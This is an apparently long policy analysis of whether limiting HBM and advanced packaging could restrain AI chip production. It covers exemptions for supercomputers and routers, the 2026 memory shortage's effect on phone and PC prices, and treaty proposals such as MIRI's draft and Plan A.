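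The reserve would need to be a fixed quantity. If a government cut HBM output by 75 percent and reserved 2 percent of the remainder for scientists, their supply would fall by three-quarters, like everyone else's. A fixed reserve equal to 2 percent of the original output would be 8 percent of the smaller supply.

### Telling simulation from AI training

El Capitan's processors are also good at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. LLNL lists the machine's 16-bit peak as 18,248 petaflops, about six times its 64-bit peak. An H100 peaks at about 0.99 petaflops in 16-bit, so El Capitan can do as much 16-bit arithmetic as about 18,000 H100s. AMD rates the MI300A, the processor in El Capitan, about two and a half times as high as LLNL's figure implies, which would make the machine equivalent to about 46,000 H100s.

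DeepSeek trained V3 in a little under two months on 2,048 H800s, which have the same 16-bit speed as H100s. By LLNL's lower figure, El Capitan can do arithmetic nine times as fast as that cluster, so on paper it could repeat the training in about a week. A laboratory with an exempt supercomputer could therefore train a strong AI model, and a government could buy a "scientific" machine for that purpose.

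However, diversion on this scale would add little to the world's total AI computing power. A 1 percent reserve would supply about six El Capitans a year. If governments used all six for AI, they would gain the equivalent of 120,000 to 290,000 H100s, or 0.5 to 1.3 percent of what Nvidia is making in 2026. That would hardly matter under a mild limit on HBM. But if the limit removed 90 percent of AI chips, the diverted computing power would equal 5 to 13 percent of the remaining output, all controlled by a few governments.

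A regulator could avoid much of this problem by exempting processors that have a lot of memory but little low-precision computing power. Fugaku would pass such a test easily. It has almost as much HBM as El Capitan, but its 16-bit computing power equals that of only about 2,200 H100s. It therefore has about 2,300 GB of HBM per H100-equivalent, compared with about 320 GB for El Capitan by LLNL's figure and 114 GB for a B300. El Capitan would be a borderline case at best.

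Scientists who could buy only processors of the first kind would lose some speed. Reguly compared a Xeon Max server with an Nvidia A100 accelerator, which had about 10 percent less measured bandwidth. The A100 was still 1.1 to 2.1 times as fast, but its lead was smallest on the programs that depended most on bandwidth. Manufacturers could also sell laboratories accelerators with the low-precision circuits switched off. That would rule out some legitimate research, since scientists now use AI too. Fujitsu, for example, promotes using Fugaku with AI to predict tsunamis.

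The alternative is to let laboratories buy full accelerators and have inspectors check what they run. Inspectors could examine job records at an open university center. But El Capitan is in a secure facility because its simulations are secret, and the United States would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors look at them. China would presumably refuse American inspectors too. A worldwide agreement might therefore have to allow each country a fixed number of uninspected machines.

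### China's supercomputers

When the American rule on HBM came out in December 2024, The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* reported that China was expected to install one or two exascale supercomputers (capable of at least a billion billion operations per second) in 2025 and two more in 2026. The Next Platform thought these machines were almost certainly meant to use HBM and that the plan might have to change.

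China had already built at least two exascale supercomputers without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to The Next Platform, Tianhe-3 and OceanLight, both installed in 2021, appear to use 14-nanometer chips with ordinary DDR4 memory. So restricting HBM probably can't stop China from building very large supercomputers. But "exascale" refers to arithmetic speed, and a machine can reach that speed on the Linpack benchmark while running weather or weapons simulations slowly. Losing HBM would most hurt work that depends on memory bandwidth, which Linpack hardly measures.

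These were predictions made within days of the rule. There is no good public measurement of how much scientific work China has lost, and even the number of Chinese exascale machines is an outside estimate.

The technical terms of License Exception HBM might have allowed a Chinese version of Fugaku. Each of Fugaku's memory stacks supplies 256 GB/s, or about 2.3 GB/s per square millimeter if it covers 110 square millimeters. This is above the control's threshold of 2 but below the exception's limit of 3.3. The processor's total processing performance is about 216, compared with 15,832 for Nvidia's H200. In practice, the exception would be of little use, because the United States has blacklisted the main organizations that design and run China's supercomputers.

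### Why routers store packets in HBM

Internet routers, by contrast, use HBM to buffer packets. When too many packets head for the same outgoing link, the router has to hold some until the link is free. Under TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, senders slow down when they notice that packets are missing, but it takes a full round trip for them to notice. The buffer absorbs packets during that delay and keeps the link busy afterwards, while the senders are sending less.

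The traditional rule is that the buffer should hold as much data as arrives in one round trip. APNIC's *Sizing router buffers* (2023), published by the Asia-Pacific internet registry, applies it to a router chip that handles 14.4 terabits per second (Tbps), with a round trip of 100 milliseconds:

14.4 trillion bits per second × 0.1 seconds ÷ 8 = 180 GB

(APNIC gives 144 GB, which seems to be a slip.) No router chip has nearly that much memory. Researchers at Stanford showed in 2004 that a router needs less when it carries many long transfers that speed up and slow down at different times. They divided the traditional buffer size by the square root of the number of transfers, so with 10,000 transfers the buffer shrinks to 1.8 GB.

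Even 1.8 GB is too much to keep on the processor die. According to APNIC, 256 megabytes of SRAM and its controller take up 15 to 20 percent of the largest possible die on a 3-nanometer process. At that rate, 1.8 GB would fill more than a whole die.

Ordinary memory would have enough room but too little speed. The router writes each packet to the buffer once and reads it once, so sending all the traffic through the buffer requires:

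14.4 Tbps × 2 ÷ 8 = 3.6 TB/s

That is the bandwidth of about 70 DDR5 channels or three HBM3E stacks. Some routers buffer packets both when they arrive and before they leave, which doubles the bandwidth they need.

Real designs need less because they use both kinds of memory. Cisco's Q200 chip normally keeps packets in a small memory on the die and moves a queue to HBM only when its outgoing link is congested, according to Cisco's *Converged Web Scale Switching and Routing Becomes a Reality* (2020). The Q200 handles 12.8 Tbps and has 8 GB of HBM, enough to hold all its traffic for 5 milliseconds. Routers at the edge of a carrier's network usually need more. *Dynamic Packet Buffering* (2018), on Cisco's xrdocs documentation site, gives a rule of thumb of 50 milliseconds, or 625 megabytes for each 100-gigabit port.

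Many major router makers use HBM. *Network ASIC Architecture Review and Case Study* (Shi, 2025) lists it in the last three generations of Juniper's Trio chips, including the 3.2 Tbps Trio 7 introduced in 2025. Broadcom's Jericho chips also combine on-die memory with a large external buffer.

Router makers buy too little HBM to influence what memory companies produce. In NANOG's *400G forwarding*, a discussion among network operators, one router engineer called networking silicon "a drop in the ocean" compared with other computing. The engineer would have preferred memory with a quarter of HBM's capacity and four times its speed, but nobody made it. If a government limited the number of HBM stacks, memory makers would have reason to make only the most profitable kind and drop the older, cheaper generations that many routers use. An exemption for routers would need to reserve production of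 those older stacks, since a router chip designed for one generation can't simply use the next.

### Routers without HBM

Router makers could go back to graphics memory. xrdocs' *NCS 5500 Buffering Architecture* (2018) describes a Cisco router whose Broadcom chip had about 900 gigabits per second of bandwidth to its GDDR5 graphics memory. Since the chip writes and reads every buffered packet, the memory could buffer about 450 gigabits per second of steady traffic, only about 3 percent of what a 14.4 terabit-per-second chip handles.

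Today's graphics memory is much faster. Four GDDR7 chips of 2 GB each would hold as much as the Q200's HBM and supply 512 GB/s, more than one HBM2E stack. They could buffer about 2 Tbps of traffic, or 16 percent of what the Q200 handles. Only congested traffic goes to external memory, so that may well be enough. A new router of this size could probably do without HBM, though it would use more power and board space.

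This would be harder for the largest routers. Juniper's Express 6, also from 2025, handles 57.6 Tbps. Holding all that traffic for 5 milliseconds takes 36 GB of memory, or 18 GDDR7 chips with a total of 576 data lines. Nvidia's biggest graphics dies have only 512, and a router also needs most of its die's edge for network links. The maker would have to accept a smaller buffer or split the traffic between more chips.

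A router can also leave out external memory. Wu (2022) describes a family of Juniper chips, Express 5, built from the same few dies in different combinations. A 14.4 Tbps version comes either with HBM2E stacks on a silicon interposer or without HBM. Without HBM, it loses more packets when traffic surges, unless the operator keeps its links less full. APNIC notes that internet providers want to keep long-distance links as full as they can because those links are expensive. A provider that had to cut the load on its links from 85 to 70 percent would need 21 percent more capacity to carry the same traffic.

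These options apply to new designs. A company that already makes a chip with HBM would have to redesign the die and the package, which usually takes years. A sudden restriction could therefore delay new routers even if later models could manage without HBM. Router makers that switched to conventional memory would also face tight supply there. TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026) warned in February that memory makers' shift to HBM was already squeezing suppliers of network equipment.

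### Programmable chips

An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure after manufacture. Engineers use FPGAs in radar, network testing and other equipment that sells in numbers too small to justify a custom chip. AMD's Versal HBM and Altera's Agilex 7 M-Series FPGAs both offer up to 32 GB of HBM2E, with about 820 GB/s of bandwidth.

Both companies also sell programmable chips without HBM. Matching 820 GB/s with DDR5-6400 would take 16 channels, so a designer who needed all that bandwidth would probably have to use several chips or buy a slower product. Designers of equipment that needs less bandwidth could switch more easily, but they would have to redesign the circuit board and often test the whole product again. For a radar or a medical scanner, this work can cost far more than the chip.

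These chips can run AI models, but they do far less arithmetic than an accelerator with the same memory. Most of them should therefore pass the processor test that Fugaku would pass.

### Switch chips and CoWoS

If the chips that direct traffic inside data centers need CoWoS at all, they need it mostly for its dense wiring. Shi lists CoWoS among the new technologies available to network chip designers. Broadcom's Tomahawk line shows why they might want it. Tomahawk 5, from 2022, is one large die that handles 51.2 Tbps. Tomahawk 6, from 2025, handles 102.4 Tbps with several smaller dies that must exchange data very quickly.

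A chip with several dies doesn't always need CoWoS, however. Wu describes a 28.8 Tbps version of Express 5 that has no HBM and connects two dies with short high-speed links, while the versions with HBM need an interposer. Such links can run through an ordinary package substrate. They use more energy per bit than the finest wiring, so if a switch maker lost access to CoWoS, its switches would probably be slower and use more power. It could also use Intel's bridges or another company's packaging, as AMD plans to do with some server processors.

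Switches generally keep their packets on the die because distances inside a data center are so short. APNIC puts a round trip there at 30 to 50 microseconds, compared with about 40 milliseconds for light in a fiber from New York to San Francisco and back. For a 102.4 Tbps switch, the traditional rule gives very different buffers:

- Inside a data center: 102.4 Tbps × 50 microseconds ÷ 8 = 0.64 GB
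- Across the United States: 102.4 Tbps × 40 milliseconds ÷ 8 = 512 GB

Sharing the buffer among many transfers reduces the first figure to an amount that fits on the die. Cisco also points out that off-chip memory can no longer keep up with all the traffic through a fast switch.

### Public networks and AI networks

Distance helps to separate public networks from AI clusters. A limit on HBM would affect the long-distance routers that carry phone calls, video and company traffic, but few of the switches that connect accelerators inside a building. A limit on CoWoS would affect the switches more, and many of them now go to AI data centers. Shi describes AI as the main force behind new network technology.

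Epoch AI leaves network equipment out of its count of AI purchases, so some of the CoWoS that the four chip designers in its count did not use in 2025 may have gone into AI switches. Restricting those switches would help a government restrain AI. But the same switch chips also connect ordinary cloud servers, and their design doesn't show where they will be used. A regulator that wanted to exempt only ordinary data centers would have to track each switch to its buyer.

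The regulator could exempt routers with HBM regardless of who buys them, because a router chip lacks the arithmetic circuits to train or run a large model and the number of stacks involved is small. Some of the exempt chips would go to AI companies, which use such routers to link data centers in different places. A 100-kilometer link has a round trip of about 1 millisecond, so it needs a far larger buffer than a link within a building. Inspectors would only need to check that the stacks reached finished router chips, since removing them from a package afterwards and using them in an accelerator would be very difficult.

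## The memory shortage of 2026 and the wafers HBM shares with ordinary memory

Restricting HBM would spare general computing only if it did not disturb the supply of other chips. The supplies of HBM and conventional memory are closely linked because the same production lines make both, as Jishnu and Ansari (2026) explain in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*. In 2026, phones and PCs became much more expensive while AI companies bought as much of both kinds of memory as they could get. A limit on HBM should therefore free some capacity for phone and PC memory. How much phone and PC buyers would gain depends largely on demand from AI data centers, which also use enormous amounts of conventional memory.

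### Why HBM needs more wafers

IDC (2025) called the competition for wafers a zero-sum game, because a wafer used to make HBM for an Nvidia accelerator cannot be used to make memory for a phone.

A gigabyte of HBM also takes about three times as much wafer as a gigabyte of conventional memory. One reason is that the vertical connections take up space on every die. Patel and colleagues compare two SK hynix products: a DDR4 die that stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimeter and an HBM3 die that stores 0.16. The other reason is that more HBM fails. I-Connect007's *HBM3e Production Surge Expected to Make Up 35% of Advanced Process Wafer* (2024) relayed TrendForce's estimate that only 50 to 60 percent of HBM was usable at the time. If 90 percent of conventional dies work, which is an assumption, the two effects together give:

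(0.296 ÷ 0.16) × (0.90 ÷ 0.55) ≈ 3.0

The ratio has not fallen since 2024, although makers have probably improved their yields. S&P Global (2026) reports that Micron puts it at more than three and expects it to rise with each generation of HBM. TechInsights puts it at three to four.

TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), published in June, gives estimates that allow a check. The last column can be calculated from the other two. In 2026, for example, of every 100 wafers, 22 yield 9 units of HBM and the other 78 yield 91 units of conventional memory.

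| Year | HBM's share of DRAM wafers at year-end | HBM's share of DRAM bits | Wafers per bit, compared with conventional memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 |
| 2027 | 30% | 13% | 2.9 |

This check is rough, because the wafer shares are for the end of each year and cover only the three largest makers.

*The memory shortage is causing a repricing of consumer electronics* (Willison, 2026) summarizes an essay in which David Oks puts HBM's share of wafers at 2 percent until recently and 20 percent by the end of 2026. The 2 percent figure is probably several years old. TrendForce forecast in 2024 that, by the end of that year, HBM would take up 35 percent of the most advanced DRAM wafers and that those would make up 40 percent of all DRAM wafers, which would put HBM at about 14 percent of the total.

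### Tools that only HBM needs

The tools specific to HBM are mainly those that make the vertical connections, and the American export rule partly covers them. According to Patel and colleagues, these tools are the main bottleneck in converting a line to HBM, so the industry measures HBM capacity by how many wafers it can fit with these connections. A converted line also needs more equipment for solder bumps, because most HBM wafers have bumps on both sides.

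Switching from HBM to conventional memory is easier, because conventional memory needs none of these machines. The maker starts new wafers with a conventional design and leaves the extra tools idle, though it can't sell HBM dies already in production as phone memory because their layout is different. It also needs enough packaging and testing equipment for the additional conventional chips. TrendForce found that memory makers tried to produce more of the smaller server modules in late 2026 but could not meet demand, according to *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026). Components, packaging and testing were all in short supply, and the wafer lines could not switch products freely.

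Memory makers have already moved some capacity back from HBM to conventional memory. Han and Kuo report in *Samsung shifts focus from HBM to DDR5 modules for higher profits* that Samsung's move away from HBM freed about 80,000 wafers a month. SK hynix has reportedly delayed converting some older HBM lines to HBM4 to serve buyers of conventional memory, according to Wccftech's *After Earning Major Profits From HBM, SK Hynix Now Plans To Prioritize*.

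*AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that OpenAI secured agreements for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, or about 40 percent of world output. That implies world output of about 2.25 million wafers a month. If HBM uses 20 percent, it takes 450,000 wafers a month and conventional memory gets 1.8 million. Samsung's shift of 80,000 wafers would then add a little over 4 percent to the supply of conventional memory. But Samsung used the wafers for DDR5 server modules, so phone and PC makers did not get them directly.

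### Phone and PC prices

IDC's latest forecast shows how badly buyers of ordinary devices have fared. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) reported the forecast on December 3, and TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) gives a more exact phone total for 2026. The 2025 PC total and the first two average prices below are calculated from IDC's growth rates.

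| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average smartphone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

Phone shipments in 2027 would be the lowest since 2012, and PC shipments the lowest since 2005. Much of the fall has already happened. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) counted 255.3 million phones in the third quarter. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) found that PC shipments fell 20.1 percent in the same quarter, but partly because sellers had stocked up earlier to beat the price rises.

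In the fourth quarter of 2026, the average phone cost 42.1 percent more than a year earlier and the average PC 34.8 percent more, according to IDC figures cited in Brecher (2026), *Bis zu 30% teurere Smartphones und Laptops*. IDC expects phone prices to peak in the second quarter of 2028.

The rise in average phone prices overstates how much more a buyer pays for the same phone, because makers are shipping fewer cheap models. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out that this shift raises the average even if no individual price changes. IDC expects makers to ship 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Their share of the market would fall from 42 to 19 percent.

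Suppose these cheap phones cost $130 on average. Then the others must have averaged about $690 in 2025 to give the overall figure of $455. With the same two prices and the 2027 mix, the average would be:

0.19 × $130 + 0.81 × $690 ≈ $584

The change in the mix of phones could therefore account for more than half of the forecast rise to $682. Some of that change is itself a price increase, because a phone that goes from $190 to $220 leaves the cheap category. People who can afford only a $100 phone are also hurt when nobody makes one, even though their loss does not appear as a higher price for any model.

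Buyers of expensive phones lose much less. IDC expects Android shipments to fall 21.4 percent in 2026 and another 15.8 percent in 2027, but iPhone shipments to fall only 2.8 percent in 2027. The shortage also affects other industries. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* describes higher costs for the telecoms company Ericsson and particular trouble for carmakers, which can't easily change suppliers because they need a long time to approve a new part.

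### How much of the shortage comes from HBM

Demand for DDR5, rather than HBM, seems to have set off the shortage, although HBM takes a large share of the wafers. I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* relays TrendForce's account that cloud companies deployed more AI servers than expected in late 2025 and built up stocks of DDR5. Memory makers then raised their prices sharply.

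Revenue per wafer supports this account. HBM needs about three times as much wafer per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so it has to sell for about three times as much per gigabyte to bring in the same revenue. HBM3E used to cost four to five times as much as server DDR5, but by the first quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce, a wafer of 64-gigabyte DDR5 server modules brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM. If demand for HBM were the main cause of the shortage, HBM should have stayed the more valuable use of a wafer.

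Server orders were still pushing prices up later in the year. Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026), relaying TrendForce on December 1, attributes most of the third quarter's rise in contract prices to American cloud companies ordering more server modules. 蘇 reports that in the fourth quarter the same kind of buyer wanted more memory for ordinary servers that run AI agents.

The quantities point the same way. HBM's share of wafers grows from 18 to 22 percent during 2026, which leaves conventional memory with 78 wafers in every 100 instead of 82, a loss of 5 percent. But in December 2025 IDC expected the total supply of DRAM to grow by 16 percent in 2026. Combined with TrendForce's shares of bits, that means conventional memory grew too:

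1.16 × (0.91 ÷ 0.92) ≈ 1.15, or 15 percent more than in 2025

Phone and PC makers nevertheless shipped about 14 percent fewer devices, so most of the additional conventional memory must have gone elsewhere, probably to servers.

Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, seems to contradict this growth, citing industry sources who expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. But TrendForce found that the makers were still shipping more memory overall, so Han's sources probably meant the memory left for customers without long-term contracts.

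IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available capacity for DRAM and flash storage. If that holds for DRAM alone, and HBM uses 20 percent of the wafers, then every 100 wafers divide roughly as follows:

- HBM: 20
- Conventional memory for AI: 30
- Conventional memory for everyone else: 50

By this count, AI uses more wafers for conventional memory than for HBM. CSIS gives a higher estimate, with data centers taking 50 to 70 percent of all memory, but that figure includes servers unrelated to AI.

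Restricting HBM could still help relieve the shortage, even though HBM isn't the main cause. The rise in HBM's share during 2026 took 5 percent of conventional memory's wafers, but a government that restricted HBM could free wafers that had shifted to HBM over many years.

### Converting the wafers

If HBM uses 20 wafers in every 100 and makers convert them all, conventional memory gets 100 wafers instead of 80:

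100 ÷ 80 = 1.25, or 25 percent more

The gain would be 28 percent with TrendForce's figure of 22 wafers for the end of 2026. Halving HBM production would free 10 wafers and add 12.5 percent. At the 16 percent annual growth IDC expected for 2026, a 25 percent gain equals about a year and a half of normal expansion.

The benefit to ordinary buyers depends on how the additional memory is divided as well as on the total. If every buyer of conventional memory got a proportional share, the supply for phones, PCs and other ordinary uses would rise from 50 wafers to 62.5. If AI companies bought all the additional memory for their servers, ordinary buyers would gain nothing. Samsung's decision to make server modules with its freed wafers suggests that a good part would go to data centers. According to TechSpot, IDC expects the same for the output of the new factories opening in 2028, because servers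 bring higher profits.

On the other hand, fewer accelerators would need less conventional memory beside them. Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* describes modules of phone-type memory for AI servers as a growing business for Micron. If half of AI's 30 wafers go into servers with accelerators, a limit that halved the number of accelerators would free another 7.5 wafers. But demand from ordinary servers that run AI agents would not fall as directly.

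AI companies could also replace HBM with slower memory, and the effect on wafer demand would depend on how much they used. TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, reports that HBM takes four times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as standard memory, and GDDR7 takes 1.7 times as much. Replacing 20 wafers' worth of HBM with the same number of gigabytes of GDDR7 would take 8.5 wafers (20 × 1.7 ÷ 4). Phone memory would take about a third as many wafers as HBM, or 6.7.

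| What AI designers do | Wafers left for other memory | Change from 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Use no substitute memory | 100 | +25% |
| Replace each gigabyte with phone memory | 93.3 | +17% |
| Replace each gigabyte with GDDR7 | 91.5 | +14% |
| Match HBM's bandwidth with GDDR7 | 62 | −22% |

If AI chip designers replaced all their HBM with the same number of gigabytes of other memory, ordinary buyers would be better off, because HBM uses more wafer per gigabyte than almost any other kind. The gain would disappear once designers installed 2.4 times as many gigabytes of GDDR7 as they now do of HBM, or three times as many of phone memory.

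The last row goes beyond that limit. The ten Rubin CPXs needed to match one Rubin's bandwidth would hold 1,280 gigabytes of GDDR7, instead of 288 gigabytes of HBM. Few designers could get enough extra processor dies to do this on a large scale, so a partial switch that uses GDDR7 only for prefill is much more likely.

### Delays and canceled factories

The wafers would take months to become usable memory. Suppose makers convert their HBM lines evenly over six months and each wafer takes three months to finish. Phone and PC makers would then get no extra memory for three months, a growing amount over the next six, and the full 25 percent only in the last three months of the year. Over that year, the supply of conventional memory would average 12.5 percent more than before. Both periods are assumptions, and a shortage of packaging and testing equipment would lengthen the conversion.

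Retail prices would fall later still. 蘇 reports that laptop makers entered the fourth quarter of 2026 with stocks of machines built with expensive memory, which they would have to sell first. Long-term agreements could also slow the fall. According to Yicai, price ceilings in these agreements cover nearly half of all purchases. 蘇 describes some of the agreements as setting a price range, so they could limit decreases as well as increases.

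IDC does not think weaker AI demand would soon end the shortage, and it expects no relief before the second half of 2028, according to Sina's *IDC：2026年全球PC出货量2.55亿台，同比下降13.9%* (2026). Hunt's *Think PC prices are bad now?* (2026) draws the same conclusion about PC sales. An HBM limit would differ from an ordinary fall in AI demand because it would force makers to find another use for a fifth of their wafers, but the stocks and contracts would be the same in both cases.

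A more serious objection is that memory makers might stop building factories. According to TrendForce's *2026 Global HBM Market Forecast*, their expansion plans concentrate on HBM. CSIS estimates that a new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes several years to become fully useful. A company that lost its HBM market might cancel a planned factory, especially since, as Willison notes, memory makers have learned from past gluts to err on the side of building too little.

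It would take a lot of canceled building to outweigh the gain. Take the extreme case, in which a limit ends HBM production and makers never add another wafer. Conventional memory then gets 100 wafers permanently. Without the limit, total capacity would grow, but HBM would take 30 percent of it by the end of 2027. Ordinary memory would get 100 wafers only once the total had reached:

100 ÷ 0.70 = 143

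That takes almost four years at 10 percent growth a year, or longer if HBM's share keeps rising. Makers would also have some reason to keep building without HBM while conventional memory stayed as profitable as it was in 2026.

That profitability may not last. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce forecasts a price of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4 in 2027, up from the previous section's estimate of roughly $2 for HBM in 2025. TrendForce also expects conventional memory prices to keep rising in 2027, but by no more than 5 percent a quarter in the second half. If both forecasts are right, makers will have good reason to move wafers back to HBM, and a limit on HBM would help ordinary buyers more in 2027 than in 2026.

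### Buyers of ordinary devices under a limit

A deep cut in HBM would probably change little for most phone and PC buyers in the first year. The additional memory would arrive late, servers would take part of it, and shops would still be selling devices made with expensive memory. Graphics card buyers could be worse off for a while. AI chips already drive most of the growth in demand for GDDR7, and manufacturers have been making server memory on the advanced production lines that GDDR7 needs. AI companies could order more GDDR7 within weeks of a limit on HBM, before any wafers switched from HBM to ordinary memory were ready.

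After the first year, the limit would probably ease the shortage. The supply of conventional memory would plausibly rise by 10 to 20 percent if designers replaced some of their HBM without trying to match its bandwidth. That could bring back some cheap phones, whose makers have been least able to pay for memory. Prices might not return to their 2025 level, because AI's demand for conventional memory would remain.

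The help would also be uneven. Makers would convert HBM's advanced production lines to DDR5 and current phone memory. Televisions, home routers and many cars use older memory, which the three large makers are giving up. 蘇 reports that buyers of these older chips now depend mostly on Taiwanese companies. Converting HBM lines would do little for these buyers, unless the makers of newer devices stopped competing with them for the same packaging and testing.

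A freeze would avoid most of the delay because makers would not need to convert existing lines. If governments held HBM at 22 percent of wafers instead of letting it reach 30, conventional memory would have 78 wafers in every 100 at the end of 2027 instead of 70, or 11 percent more. But a freeze would only slow the growth of AI computing, whereas a deep cut would reduce the number of new accelerators.

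## Proposals to halt or monitor AI chip production through its inputs

Several groups have drafted plans to slow or stop AI through its hardware. The plans rely on the same concentrated supply chain that makes HBM look easy to restrict, but they place the limit elsewhere, usually on finished AI chips or the factories that make them.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of AI much smarter than humans until researchers know how to make it safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used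 for V3, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. To enforce these limits, governments would have to find existing AI chips, track new ones and check how owners use them.

Under the treaty's article on production, inspectors would follow every AI chip from the fabrication of its HBM and logic dies, through packaging and testing, to a declared data center. If inspectors couldn't track production at a factory, that factory would have to stop making AI chips until they could, but others could continue. The treaty's council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, while allowing enough to replace old ones and expand modestly. The cap is meant to prevent "breakout", in which a country builds up capacity, leaves the treaty and develops dangerous AI before anyone can respond.

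Scher and colleagues would restrict sales of manufacturing equipment more tightly than sales of chips. Members could normally sell each other AI chips, but they would need the whole council's consent to sell equipment. A chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can produce new ones for much longer.

They also discuss banning all production of AI chips, in case governments can't monitor it or stop smuggling. Inspectors would still have to visit factories to check that they weren't making AI chips, and the world would lose any safe uses of new AI chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the companion site to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's leaders, is more confident about a ban. It argues that stopping AI chip production would be simple and need not affect consumer hardware much, and that rebuilding the supply chain elsewhere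 would probably take more than a decade. It describes these ideas as a first draft.

### Closing the factories

In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, AI researcher Krueger (2026) proposes eliminating advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would shut down much of TSMC and its closest competitors, compensate the companies, and buy back unaccounted-for chips. Krueger suggests that consumers would lose little besides AI if chip technology went back a decade, because phones and laptops haven't improved much lately.

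One reader asked whether this meant shutting TSMC entirely, since Krueger seems to expect phones and laptops to stay in production. The essay doesn't specify which factories would stay open. Four American designers' accelerators took only about a tenth of advanced wafers in 2025, so closing every factory that makes them would mostly take chips from other buyers. Phone and PC makers could in principle return to older processes, and many people would hardly notice the slower processors. But the factories that run those processes already have customers and would have to make room for the displaced chips.

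Krueger counts the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany as the main countries in the supply chain. A plan that worked through HBM would also need South Korea and Japan. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America*, all current HBM production is in South Korea, Taiwan and Japan, and no American plant makes or packages it. (That leaves out the small quantities from China.)

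### Licenses for finished chips

Other plans would let production continue and control who gets the chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country could import large numbers of leading AI chips only if an international agency had found that it followed the agency's safety rules. Member governments would first give each chip an identity number and enter it in a registry, which could start with reports from six companies. Later they would add random audits and require security features on the chips.

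Belfield wants to leave non-AI computing mostly alone and cites an estimate that leading AI chips make up less than 1 percent of all chips made on processes finer than 7 nanometers. Their share of wafers is much larger because each accelerator uses so much silicon. The agreement would also deny chips to some countries without limiting how many are made worldwide.

Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, starts with a deal between the United States and China. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) describes how auditors from both countries would work in chip companies and factories to make sure that AI chips went only to licensed customers, who would keep them in data centers that both countries could inspect.

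| Proposal | Main restriction on hardware | Role of HBM and packaging |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Monitored production, with an optional cap on AI chips | Inspectors monitor both |
| Krueger | Closing the most advanced chip factories | None of their own |
| Secure Chips Agreement | No large exports to countries that break safety rules | None of their own |
| Plan A, as Alexander describes it | Sales only to licensed customers | None of their own |

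None of these proposals would limit HBM or CoWoS as such. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements into categories, none of which is a limit on HBM or packaging. Two of the eight proposals, MIRI's draft and one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would cap chip production, and six would track it.

Koopmanschap and Barten come close to defending the idea. They argue that governments could halt AI chip production as a last resort because there are so few chip factories, packaging plants, HBM makers and lithography machine suppliers. They also say no alternative to TSMC's CoWoS matches its scale or yield. That is a fair description of 2026, but Intel's customers plan volume production with EMIB-T in 2027, and Tom's Hardware mentions a report that Google has booked Intel to package more than 3 million of its accelerators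 in 2028. A halt that relied only on TSMC's packaging lines would therefore have to come soon.

### Recognizing an AI chip by its memory

Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could distinguish AI chips from phone processors by the AI chips' large HBM capacity and their circuits for multiplying matrices, the main arithmetic in AI. The public version of these notes on If Anyone Builds It cites the same test as a reason to expect little harm to other products.

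The chips in earlier sections make it possible to try the test. The table uses total processing performance, the measure in the American export rules:

| Chip | HBM | Total processing performance | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 40,000 | AI |
| AMD MI300A, in El Capitan | 128 GB | 6,300 to 15,700 | Simulation, AI |
| Fujitsu A64FX, in Fugaku | 32 GB | 216 | Simulation |
| Cisco Q200 | 8 GB | Very low | Internet routing |
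| Huawei 950PR | Probably none | 8,000 | AI |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 | None | 8,000 | Workstations, AI |

If the threshold were 64 GB of HBM, the B300 and the MI300A would count as AI chips, while Fugaku's processor and the router chip would not. That is a sensible result, though arguably not for the MI300A, which powers the El Capitan supercomputer. But the test would miss the 950PR, which Huawei built for AI, and the RTX Pro 6000, which can also run AI models.

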